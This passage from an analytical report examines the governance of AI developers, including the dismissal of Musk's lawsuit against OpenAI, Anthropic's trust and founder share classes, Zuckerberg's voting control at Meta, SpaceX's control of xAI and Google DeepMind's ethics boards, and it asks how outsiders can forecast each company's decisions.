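Musk tried to reverse OpenAI's turn towards profit through the courts, without relying on the attorneys general. He had given OpenAI about $38 million in its early years, and in 2024 he sued the company, Altman and its president, Greg Brockman. Microsoft was also a defendant. Musk accused OpenAI's leaders of "stealing a charity", saying they had broken an understanding that it would remain a nonprofit for the public's benefit and had enriched themselves. OpenAI's lawyers answered that it had never made a binding agreement to remain purely a nonprofit,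 and that it needed a commercial arm to pay for its research, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Refuses to Accept OpenAI Lawsuit Defeat* (2026).

After a three-week trial in Oakland, the jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late under the statute of limitations. IBTimes Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) gives the cut-off dates for his three claims as August 2021, November 2021 and August 2022. The jurors found that any harm to him had occurred before those dates, and that he knew, or should have known, about OpenAI's shift towards profit years before he sued. The verdict was advisory, so the decision was left to Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who accepted the jury's finding and dismissed the case on 18 May 2026.

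The court dismissed Musk's claims because they were too late, so it never had to decide whether OpenAI had broken its founding commitments. OpenAI's structure will therefore probably survive his lawsuit, but forecasters can't infer from the dismissal whether a court would let another developer restructure in the same way if a donor sued in time. The attorneys general did not settle that question either, as California's memorandum expressly leaves the parties' rights in other lawsuits unchanged.

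Musk called the ruling a technicality and promised to appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The appeal that IBTimes Australia reported later that summer was brought by Musk's company xAI in a separate case, in which it accuses OpenAI of stealing trade secrets about data centres. To win the charity case, Musk would have to overturn the finding on timing and then prove his claims.

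### A listing put off to 2027

With the lawsuit dismissed, OpenAI could prepare to sell shares to the public, but it has put off the sale. In June 2026 The Decoder's *Altman won't go public for less than $1 trillion* (2026) relayed a *New York Times* report that OpenAI was leaning towards a sale in 2027. Three people involved in the discussions had told the newspaper that Altman rejected any valuation below $1 trillion. In August the finance chief, Sarah Friar, told employees that OpenAI "will be a public company in 2027", though she left open an earlier date.

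In September Altman said OpenAI would not rush to list, as Estrada reported in *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount* (2026). He ruled out 2026 and said the company had a lot to do on safety and alignment, according to Financial Express' *Sam Altman calls 2026 an ‘ill-advised moment’ for OpenAI IPO, eyes 2027* (2026). By 1 December OpenAI expected to list in the first half of 2027. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026), which names no source, adds that investors had shown less interest in OpenAI's latest private fundraising than the company hoped. OpenAI cut the amount it sought to raise from $30 billion to at most $20 billion, and its target valuation from at least $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion.

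An outsider who read the June reports could have forecast the delay without knowing the reason for it, but the reason matters for forecasting when OpenAI will list. If Altman is waiting for a good price, OpenAI should list once investors' demand recovers. If he is waiting for progress on safety, strong demand alone won't be enough. OpenAI was already seeking more than $1 trillion in September, which somewhat supports his explanation, but the weak demand since then is also a commercial reason to wait.

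A listing would not by itself end the Foundation's right to appoint the directors. New public shareholders could vote on directors only if the Foundation approved shares with that right or the company used the agreement's exception for certain acquisitions and an existing share class. If the listing would materially reduce the Foundation's rights, the Foundation would have to give Bonta's office 21 days' notice before consenting. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm publicly that the safety committee's contract and the Foundation's power over the board will both continue after the listing.

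## Anthropic: a trust that elects most directors and founders who hold most votes

Most of the people who run OpenAI's foundation also sit on the board of the company they oversee. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has a similar power, electing four of the company's seven directors, but none of its trustees is a director. Since Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026, however, its seven co-founders have held a majority of the votes on general shareholder matters. An outsider trying to forecast a decision therefore first has to find out whether the board or the shareholders will make it.

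### The trust that Anthropic announced in 2023

Anthropic's founders planned something like the trust from the start. Their first investors agreed in 2021 to a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" that was not due to elect a director until 2023. In the meantime the founders asked lawyers and scholars to look for ways to defeat the design, and Anthropic announced the revised version in 2023. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, three of the company's outside lawyers, describes how the trust works.

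The trust is a purpose trust under Delaware law, and its stated purpose matches the company's. It obliges the trustees to ensure that Anthropic balances profit against its mission and the interests of people its conduct affects. Anthropic created a special class of stock, Class T, which only the trust holds, to enable the trustees to do this.

Class T stock at first let the trustees elect one of Anthropic's five directors. The number was to rise to two and then three as time passed or the company raised enough money, and Anthropic promised that the trust would elect a majority within four years. The company reasoned that a young firm works best when few people have to agree, and that outside checks matter more as its products affect more people. It also gave investors in its third and later funding rounds a director of their own.

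The trustees also have a right to advance notice of certain actions, which gives them time to speak to their directors, or replace them, before the company acts. By 2026 these actions included transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else and transferring a majority of the shares, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* by the pseudonymous forum writer loops (2026).

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Since then the trustees have chosen their own successors, as the directors of many hospitals do. Each trustee serves a one-year term, so the others decide every year whether to keep that colleague.

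Anthropic called the trust an experiment and made it amendable. Trustees and shareholders can amend it together, and until the trust gained the right to elect a majority of the board, trustees could also amend it with the directors. A large enough supermajority of shareholders can change the trust without the trustees' consent. Anthropic called this a "failsafe" and said the required majority grows with the trust's power, but its announcement gave no percentages. In June 2026 Fortune (2026) presented the investors' ability to end the trust as the key difference from OpenAI, and reported that Fried and Reiter prefer Anthropic's model. They prefer it because they worry that guardians may go too far, and Anthropic's investors had a way to stop them.

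### How the trust filled its seats

Jay Kreps, who left in May 2026 after two years, is the trust's first appointee whose appointment is easy to date. The trust also appointed Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, and Chris Liddell, a former official in Donald Trump's White House. Anthropic's announcement of Liddell's appointment did not mention who had appointed him, so loops had to infer it by elimination.

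On 14 April 2026 the trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug maker Novartis, to the board. Kingston, a business ethics professor, notes that Anthropic announced that trust-appointed directors now made up a majority. The board had grown to seven seats, and the trust had filled four. The company had met its September 2027 deadline more than a year early.

The trust appointees' majority lasted about a month. Kreps resigned in May, presumably because of a conflict of interest, according to loops, and the trust had still not replaced him on 7 October. That left three trust appointees and three other directors: Dario Amodei, the chief executive; his sister Daniela Amodei; and Yasmin Razavi, the investors' representative. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive broke ties unless he had a conflict of interest, so Kreps's resignation would have given Dario Amodei the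 deciding vote if the two groups had disagreed that summer.

The 2023 announcement would have let a forecaster correctly predict how many seats the trust could fill, but not that it would leave one empty for months. Financial Express's list of insiders' shareholdings, taken from the later prospectus, still names only three trust appointees. To estimate the trust's influence over a particular decision, a forecaster needs to know who is in office at the time.

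### Five classes of shares

The table shows who holds each class of Anthropic's stock and what rights each class carries. It is based on the cover of Anthropic's registration statement and the reports on its share structure.

| Class | Holder | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and other shareholders | One vote per share on general matters | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
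| F | Founder LLC, one share | 50.1% of the vote on general matters | No |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust, one share | Elects and removes four directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few limited matters | No |

The listing changed who elects the other three directors. Previously, holders of ordinary shares chose two, and investors with preferred shares chose the third, Razavi. Now Class F and Class A holders together elect all three, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Because Class F has most of those votes, the founders can fill the seat that Anthropic once reserved for its investors.

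Anthropic is a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules because its trust can elect most of the board, UA.News reports. Nasdaq excuses a company from some requirements if one holder or group has more than half the votes for its directors. Anthropic uses the exemption only for its nominating and governance committee, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. Other listed companies must normally fill this committee with independent directors, but Anthropic's includes its president, Daniela Amodei.

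### Counting the votes

Besides the Class F share, the founders own some of the Class A shares, which together carry the remaining 49.9% of the general vote. According to Financial Express, each founder's own stock carries about 1.6% of the total vote after the listing. That comes to about 11.2% for all seven. If they agree, they have about 61.3% of the vote, including the Class F share.

The founders don't all have to agree, because any four can direct the Class F share through Founder LLC, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. Suppose four founders support a proposal while the other three and every outside shareholder oppose it. The four have 50.1% of the votes from the Class F share and 6.4% from their own stock, so they win by 56.5% to 43.5%, even though they own only about 13% of the Class A stock.

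Unlike Zuckerberg at Meta, Dario Amodei therefore cannot decide a shareholder vote alone; he needs the support of three of the other founders. An outsider predicting a close vote has to consider the opinions of seven people, although four are enough to settle it. Benjamin Mann, often called a co-founder, has worked at Anthropic since January 2021 but is not a member of Founder LLC and has no vote in it.

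If the founders cannot agree, Founder LLC follows the other shareholders, provided enough Class A holders vote. Seven founders voting yes or no will always produce a majority, so this rule matters only if someone abstains, a founder leaves, or the decision needs more than a simple majority, as some do according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*.

Suppose one founder abstains and the others split three to three, voting their own shares the same way. Each founder owns about 3.2% of Class A, so each side starts with 9.6%. Outside investors own roughly 77.6%. If they split 60% to 40% in favour, the proposal gets about 58% of the Class A votes cast. The Class F share then divides in the same proportion, so the proposal passes. Outside shareholders decide the result here, even though they would have lost to any four founders who agreed.

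Because the Class F share's 50.1% of the vote is fixed, new shares dilute only the founders' own stock. If Anthropic doubled the number of Class A shares and the founders bought none, their own stock would fall to 5.6% of the vote, but they would still have 55.7% in total. Strategic partners' sales of Class N shares to unaffiliated buyers have the same diluting effect, because the shares generally become voting Class A shares when sold.

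The founders' pledge to give 80% of their Anthropic shares to charity could matter more. If they gave those shares away and the recipients voted independently, the founders' combined share of the votes would drop to about 52.3%. But a founder can donate shares and still vote them. Dario Amodei holds irrevocable proxies to vote 4.6 million shares that belong to donor-advised funds, which are accounts that hold money for charity.

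### If the trust wanted a new chief executive

During OpenAI's crisis in November 2023, investors and clients asked Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same could happen there. He told them it could not, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. The trust was then only beginning to gain its board seats. It can now elect most of the board, so its trustees could bring about the CEO's dismissal.

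Suppose the trustees decide that the chief executive, who is one of the seven founders, should be dismissed. NDTV Profit explains that they cannot dismiss him directly because their authority is over the directors. They would first have to persuade the four Class T directors, who owe their duties to the company and are free to disagree. If these directors refused, the trustees could remove them and elect replacements who agreed, and the new directors could then dismiss the chief executive by four votes to three.

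This assumes that all four seats are full. If one is empty and the other six directors divide equally, the chief executive keeps his job. He could not have used the old charter's tie-break to save himself, because voting on his own dismissal would be an obvious conflict of interest, but he would not have needed it, since a tied vote fails. Trustees planning a dismissal would have to fill the vacant seat first, and the founders might take the appointment as a warning.

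The founders could not block the dismissal as shareholders, because the board chooses the chief executive and their 50.1% of the vote does not count in electing the Class T directors. They could pass a resolution supporting him, but directors would not normally have to follow it. He could remain on the board, because Class F and Class A holders elect him as a director and the trust has no power over that seat. His successor might then report to a board on which the dismissed chief executive and his allies held three of the seven seats.

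The board's reasons for dismissing the chief executive could also affect how the founders vote. The Straits Times reports that a founder can lose his place in Founder LLC if he quits, dies, sells too many shares or is removed for "cause". If the board dismissed the chief executive for cause and he lost his place, the six remaining members could split three to three. If it dismissed him for poor judgment that fell short of cause, he might still help direct the Class F share.

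Protos quotes Anthropic's warning that public buyers of its Class A shares cannot change the outcome of a shareholder vote or director election "regardless of how they vote". They could sell their shares or, if they held enough stock, sue the directors, though the safe harbor would probably protect them.

The founders' best response might be to change the trust. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that they can overrule it with the employees' help. If so, the trustees might still succeed at first, because a board can dismiss a chief executive in an afternoon, whereas a listed company usually needs weeks to organise a shareholder vote. The founders and staff might then remove the trustees' powers and reinstate the chief executive.

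### How much power the trust has

The trust has some power even though the people it oversees may be able to overrule it. To do so, the founders would need the employees' support, and persuading thousands of people is harder than persuading four founders. The trust can also influence the company without dismissing anyone, because a chief executive who knows that the trustees could replace most of the board has a reason to take their objections seriously.

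The trust's choice of directors also affects routine oversight. KSL reports that the board's safety and risk committee consists of two trust appointees, Narasimhan and Liddell. Hastings, also appointed by the trust, is the lead independent director. The founders cannot use their votes to remove any of the three from the board.

Mowshowitz nevertheless expects the founders to run Anthropic indefinitely. He may be right about most decisions, because managers make them and Anthropic did not design the trust to intervene in everyday business. In 2023 Anthropic said it expected the trustees to focus mainly on extreme events, such as a model that might cause a catastrophe. A forecaster predicting subscription prices or routine release dates can ignore the trust almost completely.

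If the founders and trustees clashed over something important, employees would probably decide who won, as they did at OpenAI in 2023. On Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic's employees could vote to overrule the trust instead of threatening to resign, as OpenAI's did. If they were as united as OpenAI's employees, they would soon reverse a founder's dismissal, but the founders might lack the votes to do so if many employees shared the trustees' fears about a dangerous model. Outsiders can therefore learn something about the trust's power from what employees reveal about their confidence in the founders.

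The trust could also be weak because the directors it elects share the shareholders' interests. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, but these directors do. Narasimhan's 176,050 shares were worth about $14.6 million at the offering price of $83. Hastings and Liddell each had 9,410 shares, worth about $780,000, and Liddell and his wife had expressed interest in buying up to $3 million more. A charitable fund that Hastings established was interested in buying up to $300 million of stock, though he would not gain personally from its investment. These sums may mean little to wealthy people, but they give the directors a reason to care about the share price.

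*Anthropic's Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure* (Frazier, 2026) describes the main question as what would make a commitment to safety last when it conflicts sharply with profit. Harvard law professor Roberto Tallarita and Lucian Bebchuk, who together criticised stakeholder governance, thought that two pressures, elections and pay, make directors favour shareholders. The trust removes the election pressure from four directors but leaves some of the pressure from pay. It also does nothing about the pay of the executives, who bring the board most of its decisions. Dario Amodei received nearly $18 million for 2025, largely in stock and options.

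### How independent the trustees are

The trust now has four members and a vacancy. The chair is Neil Buddy Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and is the only one of the original five trustees left. The others are Richard Fontaine, who heads the Center for a New American Security, a research institute; Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, who joined in July 2026; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist. On 21 October, Kahn (2026) reported Stubbs's appointment in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*.

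None of the trustees depends on Anthropic for a reputation or a career, and investors cannot vote them out at an annual meeting. They are therefore more independent than shareholders, who usually care about their returns, and than most directors of OpenAI's foundation.

But the trustees are not entirely separate from the people they oversee. Before choosing a new trustee, they must consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive and consider their views, though Morley and colleagues do not describe any right for the company to reject a candidate. Even without a veto, the chief executive may influence the choice if the trustees want to keep a good working relationship with him. Outsiders cannot see these conversations, so they cannot tell whether the trustees picked their own first choice.

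The trust's latest vacancy arose in August 2026, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, left to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. There is no evidence that he was lenient toward Anthropic as a trustee. Still, trustees with no financial stake in the company could hope for a well-paid job there later. Requiring former trustees to wait before joining the company would reduce that concern.

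The trustees also rely on Anthropic to tell them what it is doing. Their agreement with the company lets them ask for any information or resources reasonably suited to the trust's purpose. Anthropic may refuse, for example, to protect confidential customer information or to avoid an expense clearly out of proportion to the benefit. These exceptions seem reasonable, but if trustees wanted to know how a military or intelligence customer was using a model, Anthropic might argue that the answer was confidential.

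Trustees need expertise as well as access to ask the right questions. One of the original trustees was Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who has since joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. None of the four current trustees is known mainly for work in that field. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. Bernanke and Fontaine may be well placed to recognise an economic or security danger, and Stubbs uses AI in his research, but all three would probably have to ask others whether a model's safety tests were adequate. An appointment to the vacant seat would show whether the trustees see this lack of expertise as a problem.

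Few people can hold the trustees to account for doing too little. The company can sue to enforce the trust agreement, and so can groups of shareholders who have owned enough stock for long enough. Neither has much reason to complain about trustees who are too lenient with the company. Morley and colleagues mention no such right for members of the public, whom the trust is meant to protect.

### When the special shares end

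If fewer than three eligible founders remain in Founder LLC for 90 days in a row, a 450-day transition begins, after which Anthropic takes back the Class F share and all the Class E shares without paying for them. Five of the seven founders would have to leave before the 90 days could start, and the full process would take about a year and a half. The Straits Times reports that founders' successors also count, so even five departures might not be enough. Libnanews adds that other events, such as the dissolution of Founder LLC, can end the arrangement.

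When Class F ends, Class A holders will elect the three general directors and decide other shareholder matters. The trust will keep its four seats as long as its Class T share remains, so investors probably won't gain control when the founders leave. The employees' shares will disappear with the founders' share, so the two groups will no longer be able to combine those votes against the trustees. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on, though through directors rather than by managing the company itself.

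According to KSL, the board will also be divided into three groups of similar size, with directors serving three-year terms. Investors could then replace only some of the directors in any one year. Companies have often used this arrangement to discourage hostile takeovers, and Anthropic has long worried about the wrong people gaining control of its technology. The change should make the board's membership easier to predict from year to year, but it should also make directors somewhat less accountable.

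The prospectus also covers the loss of the trust's share. KSL reports that directors would still have to follow the provisions on Anthropic's public benefit purpose even if someone with no commitment to the mission obtained the Class T stock. They would still have a duty to consider the mission, but the new holder could choose directors who gave it little weight. If the Class T share disappeared and its four seats passed to the general vote, the founders could elect the whole board for as long as they kept their Class F stock.

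### The agreements outsiders need

Before the listing, shareholders could end the trust by a route that was not in the company's charter. The charter let Anthropic convert Class T stock into ordinary shares only if the trust and supermajorities of several other classes agreed. loops concluded that any way to overrule the trustees must be in the trust agreement, which was not public on 7 October 2026 and which the trust had no obligation to publish.

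A second unpublished document, the Voting Agreement, could be just as important. The charter implies that the trust is a party to it, and loops notes that it might require the trustees to choose directors in certain ways. If it does, the trust has less freedom in filling its four seats than it appears to. Before the listing, investors also had a private agreement with the company that probably gave their director additional powers.

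loops urged Anthropic to publish the trust and voting agreements at once, but accepted that it might do so as part of the listing. The prospectus has since explained how Founder LLC votes and when the Class F share ends. To forecast a conflict between the founders and the trustees, an outsider would also need the exact majority that can change the trust, the classes that count towards it and any limits on whom the trustees may elect. Somebody who knows that the founders have 61.3% of the general vote still cannot tell how many employees they would have to win over.

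## Control by one founder or a parent company: Meta, xAI and Google DeepMind

To predict a close vote at Anthropic, an outsider has to consider seven founders, four trustees and perhaps thousands of employees. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg can settle an ordinary shareholder vote alone, and Elon Musk can do the same at SpaceX, which owns xAI. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, so its leaders can decide only what Alphabet leaves to them. Anyone can find out in a few minutes who controls these three developers, but predicting what those people will do has proved much harder.

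### How Zuckerberg outvotes everyone else

Meta's Class A shares carry one vote each and its Class B shares carry ten. According to Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026), Zuckerberg controlled 99.8% of the Class B shares on 1 April 2026. Together with a few Class A shares, these gave him 60.8% of the votes with about 13.5% of the stock.

Zuckerberg's majority of the vote is more at risk from selling his own shares than from Meta issuing new ones. Meta could issue another 1.2 billion one-vote shares, more than half as many as it has now, before he lost his majority. But he could sell only about 110 million shares, roughly a third of his holding, before his share of the vote fell to half, because Class B shares normally turn into one-vote shares when sold. Meta agreed in November 2026 not to issue the non-voting shares until after the 2027 trial. Those shares would remove the limit on his sales,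 since he could sell them and keep all his votes.

At Meta's annual meeting in May 2026, the pension plan of NorthStar Asset Management asked the board to phase out the shares that carry ten votes each, perhaps over seven years. The proposal lost by 3.65 billion votes to 1.31 billion, according to Meta's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026). If Zuckerberg cast all his votes against it, about 85% of the other votes were in favour. John Elkann, a director who runs the investment company Exor, kept his seat, but if Zuckerberg cast all his votes for Elkann, 55% of the other votes went against him.

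Meta's board replied to NorthStar that the share structure lets managers focus on the long term, and that independent directors protect the other shareholders. All the directors except Zuckerberg meet Nasdaq's test of independence. But the test mainly concerns directors' jobs and financial ties, and Zuckerberg has enough votes to replace any director at the next annual meeting, including one who opposed him on an important question.

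Meta's other shareholders might not have supervised its AI work more closely if they had controlled the company. A proposal for a report on how Meta uses data to train AI won only about a third of the votes not cast by Zuckerberg, and one about the privacy risks of its chatbots won about a fifth. Most of the other shareholders wanted equal voting rights, but they sided with management on these two proposals.

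### Open, closed and open again

Meta's model releases are a good test of how well outsiders can forecast a company that one person controls. The main question has been whether Meta would publish its models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who has the weights can modify the model and run it on their own computers, and the developer can't take the weights back after publishing them.

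In July 2024 Zuckerberg published an essay in favour of open models. He said that Meta did not make its money selling access to AI, so giving models away cost it little, and that he did not want the company to depend on a competitor's closed technology. He also argued that open models were safer because more people could examine them. By April 2025 people had downloaded Meta's Llama models more than a billion times. A few months later, Zuckerberg wrote that more powerful AI would bring new safety risks and that Meta would have to be careful about what it released openly.

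On 8 April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark, its first model designed to reason through a problem step by step, but did not release the weights. Fortune (2026) called it even more proprietary than the paid models of Meta's rivals. Axios had reported two days earlier that Meta would release closed versions first, for safety and competitive reasons. Meta said it hoped to open later versions but gave no date, so developers who had built products on Llama could not plan around them.

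Four months later Zuckerberg changed course again. On 10 August Meta released the weights of Muse Glimmer, a group of models small enough to run on a laptop. Meta had trained them on Muse Spark's outputs (distillation), according to Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model*. Ars Technica reported in *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) that Meta also promised to open the more powerful Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks.

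Zuckerberg explained the decision in an essay of about 6,500 words. According to Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, he complained of American restrictions that benefit foreign laboratories and wanted the United States and its allies to lead in open models. He also warned that it would be dangerous for a few companies, institutions or governments to control advanced AI (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Publishing a model's weights spreads control of it, but Zuckerberg alone can decide whether Meta's next model will be open.

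Zuckerberg's reasons for favoring open models in 2024 were a better guide to Meta's later decisions than his conclusion that they were the way forward, which would have misled a forecaster about Muse Spark. Meta loses little by giving a model away only while the model gives it no advantage that a rival could copy, so an outsider could have expected him to hesitate once Meta had a model worth protecting. He still wanted to avoid depending on competitors in 2026, which gave him a reason to release a small model that developers might adopt instead of other companies' products.

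On this account, Meta releases the models it can give away without much loss and keeps its best model to itself for a while. The account fits both decisions, but it is easy to construct afterwards, and nobody could have used it in March 2026 to predict the month in which the policy would change. It would also be less convincing if Meta opened its strongest model while that model was still competitive. Ars Technica calls Meta's AI strategy "struggling", which suggests another explanation. Zuckerberg may favour openness more when Meta is behind, because free models hurt rivals that sell theirs. A forecaster would then need to know how he rates Meta's position, and he may rate it differently from outsiders.

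Shareholders could have done almost nothing about this. None of the ten proposals they put on the ballot in May concerned open models, and such proposals are usually only requests to the board. A shareholder who sued over Muse Spark would have faced the business judgment rule, because Zuckerberg had no obvious personal conflict of interest in keeping a model closed. He does have a conflict in the plan for non-voting shares, so the lawsuit over that plan has a chance of succeeding.

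### Is one person easier to forecast than a board?

A group can be easier to predict than one person. Suppose an outsider thinks a founder has a 70% chance of approving a release. The best forecast is approval, and it will be right 70% of the time. Now suppose seven directors decide by majority vote, and each independently has the same 70% chance of approving. At least four of them will approve about 87% of the time, so the outsider can forecast the board's decision more accurately with the same knowledge about each person.

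Real directors are seldom independent of one another, since they read the same papers and listen to the same chief executive. If all seven always vote together, the forecast is no better than one for a single founder. Outsiders also know far more about Zuckerberg than about most directors, because he has explained his views in public for twenty years. Someone who could predict his decisions correctly nine times out of ten would do better than the forecaster who knows seven directors only partly.

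Timing is the bigger difficulty in predicting a founder's decisions. A board that plans to reverse a policy usually has to discuss it, and people who lose the argument may talk to journalists or resign. Zuckerberg can reverse one without persuading anyone, so outsiders may get no warning before the announcement.

### xAI's route into SpaceX

Musk has controlled xAI since it was founded, but its corporate structure has changed repeatedly. He gave xAI benefit corporation status, then quietly dropped it when he began combining his businesses. On 28 March 2025 xAI bought X, formerly Twitter, and on 2 February 2026 SpaceX bought xAI. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a late draft of its prospectus, treats both mergers as deals between companies under common control, because Musk controlled both companies each time.

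SpaceX then sold shares to the public at $135 each and expected trading to start on 12 June, according to *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Pricing of Initial Public Offering* (2026). The banks used their full option to buy extra shares (SpaceX, 2026), so the offering raised about $86 billion. SpaceX had calculated that Musk would hold about 82.3% of the votes in that case.

Before SpaceX's listing, investors who objected to its governance structure wrote in a letter, reported by Fortune (2026), that Musk owned about 42% of the equity. Only holders of the company's ten-vote Class B shares can remove him as chief executive, as chairman or from the board. Because he holds most of those shares, the investors pointed out, nobody can remove him without his consent.

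It would also be harder for Musk than for Zuckerberg to lose control by selling shares. Class B holders elect just over half of SpaceX's directors in a separate vote, for as long as a single Class B share exists, so Musk can choose most of the board with only a majority of the Class B shares. His portion of these tends to grow when other holders sell, because the shares they sell generally convert to Class A. If Musk sold enough to lose that majority, another holder or group could gain control of the company, and outsiders would have to predict the decisions of that holder or group instead of Musk's.

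SpaceX is a Texas corporation, and its bylaws use several recent Texas rules that protect its managers from shareholders:

- Shareholders need 3% of the stock to sue on the company's behalf. At the offering price, that was about $53 billion.
- They must prove that a director or officer broke a duty through fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of law or an act beyond the company's powers.
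- They must bring their case in the Texas Business Court, or in arbitration if another court refuses to send it there. They give up the right to a jury and cannot sue as a class.
- To put most kinds of proposal to a vote, they must have held 3% for six months and must solicit support from holders of at least 67% of the voting power.

Only Musk and a few very large investors could easily meet the first of these conditions. Since Anthropic listed in November 2026, its shareholders have needed only $2 million of stock to sue over the directors' duty to balance interests. To meet the last condition, a shareholder must solicit holders of 67% of the votes, which means asking Musk, because all the other shareholders together hold less than 18%. At Meta, by contrast, an individual investor, John Chevedden, put a proposal on the 2026 ballot.

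Courts may not enforce all of these rules. SpaceX takes the view that a state court can hear claims under federal securities law, but it warned investors that this view was untested. A federal court had, however, upheld a similar ownership threshold at another Texas company. If the rules survive, they make SpaceX less accountable than Meta and somewhat easier to predict. Meta postponed its share plan in November 2026 after pension funds sued, which surprised anyone who had looked only at Zuckerberg's votes. SpaceX investors would find it much harder to disrupt Musk's plans with a lawsuit.

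### What SpaceX told investors about AI

SpaceX's listing gave outsiders a better view of xAI's finances than they had while xAI was private. Fortune (2026), using an earlier version of the prospectus, reported that SpaceX had revenue of $18.7 billion in 2025 and lost $4.27 billion in the first quarter of 2026, compared with $528 million a year earlier. The AI division was among those that lost money in the quarter. According to techyes (2026), about 60% of the group's capital spending in 2025, or roughly $20 billion, went to xAI.

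SpaceX listed expanding its AI computing first among its planned uses of the money from the offering, ahead of rockets and satellites. It also said it might launch satellites that do AI computing in orbit as early as 2028. Outsiders can reasonably expect Musk to keep spending heavily on AI. But SpaceX kept "significant flexibility" over how it spends the money, and its stated mission includes making life multiplanetary and understanding "the true nature of the universe". These aims don't help outsiders predict whether xAI will delay a model after a bad safety test.

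Even if outsiders correctly predict what AI product Musk wants to build, they can't assume that he will build it at xAI. SpaceX's charter lets him own and run businesses that compete with it, and he may offer an opportunity to one of his other companies first. SpaceX and Tesla, the carmaker he also runs, are already working together on two early-stage projects, Macrohard and Terafab, but they have not settled how to divide the costs or the intellectual property.

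### Google DeepMind's attempts at independence

DeepMind's founders asked for limits on their owner's control but never got any that outsiders could see. *Google Beat Facebook for DeepMind, Creates Ethics Board* (Efrati, 2014) reported that Google agreed to create an ethics board when it bought the London laboratory in January 2014. Google and DeepMind did not publish the names of the board's members. Outsiders could not ask the members for their reasons or check whether they had ever stopped a project, so the promise of a board was of very little use to forecasters.

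The founders later tried to change DeepMind's legal position. Among other ideas, they wanted a structure that nonprofit groups use, because they believed no single company should control such powerful technology. In April 2021 Demis Hassabis told staff that the negotiations had failed, according to Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021), which quotes the *Wall Street Journal*. He said an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's research and its uses.

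This time, some of the members' names were public. Fudzilla (2021) reported that Mustafa Suleyman, a DeepMind co-founder who had moved to Google, already sat on the board, and that DeepMind's chief operating officer, Lila Ibrahim, was about to join. The board reviewed new projects and products, and its members could raise objections. But most of them worked for the company whose products they reviewed, and Google could presumably replace them or overrule their advice.

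An outsider who had known about DeepMind's talks with Google could have predicted how they would end. Google had already bought DeepMind, so it had little to gain by giving up control, and the founders had little to offer in return beyond their willingness to stay. In contrast, Anthropic's founders got their first investors to agree to the first version of their trust before they needed much larger sums, and OpenAI's nonprofit set its terms before it accepted investors' money. But outsiders learned of DeepMind's long negotiation mainly after it ended, from people who spoke to a newspaper, so hardly anyone could have predicted the outcome at the time.

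It is still hard for outsiders to tell who approves a Gemini model, Google's main line of AI models. Formally, Alphabet's board has authority over everything the company does and delegates most of it to Alphabet's chief executive, who can delegate it again. Larry Page and Sergey Brin together have enough votes to replace the directors. In its February 2025 safety framework, Google DeepMind named internal councils of Google employees that may have to approve its response when a model comes close to a dangerous capability.

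When Hassabis gave up day-to-day control in August 2026, the *Financial Times* described the change as a return of power to Brin. That may mean that Brin sets priorities or that he personally approves important releases, and outsiders would forecast decisions differently in each case. They can name several people who could stop a model's release but cannot tell whose consent is required.

### Why a division discloses less than its parent

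Alphabet has to publish a great deal about itself because its shares are publicly traded. American securities law requires a listed company to tell investors what matters to the value of the whole company, so a larger parent can more easily treat a given loss as too small to report. If a safety problem delayed a model and cost $500 million in sales, the loss would be about 2.7% of SpaceX's 2025 revenue but only 0.25% of Meta's $201 billion. Investors might still care about a small loss if it revealed a serious danger, so a company's size does not always excuse it from reporting one.

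A parent also chooses, within limits, how to divide up its accounts, which follow the way its managers run the business. Meta splits its costs between its social apps (82%) and Reality Labs (18%), which makes virtual-reality headsets and smart glasses. It has no separate line for its AI laboratory, so outsiders cannot easily tell how much it spends on Muse. SpaceX does report on an AI division, so they can see that xAI's business loses money.

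Disclosure about people also covers mainly the parent company. Meta names its directors, lists their shareholdings and reports how many votes each one received. The head of a laboratory inside a larger company may have more influence over a release than any of those directors, but shareholders never vote on that person. The company usually doesn't have to publish the limits of that person's authority, and a division has no annual meeting where someone could ask about them.

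The governance entries in the Future of Life Institute's index show this difference. The entries for OpenAI and Anthropic run to several paragraphs on boards, trusts and legal duties. Apart from a note on the edition, Google DeepMind's full entry is "For-profit company (part of Google)". The entry is short partly because Google DeepMind has a simple legal form, with no trust or foundation to describe. But the company also has procedures for deciding when a model is safe to release, and outsiders trying to forecast those decisions have much less to read.

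### DeepSeek, Mistral and Safe Superintelligence

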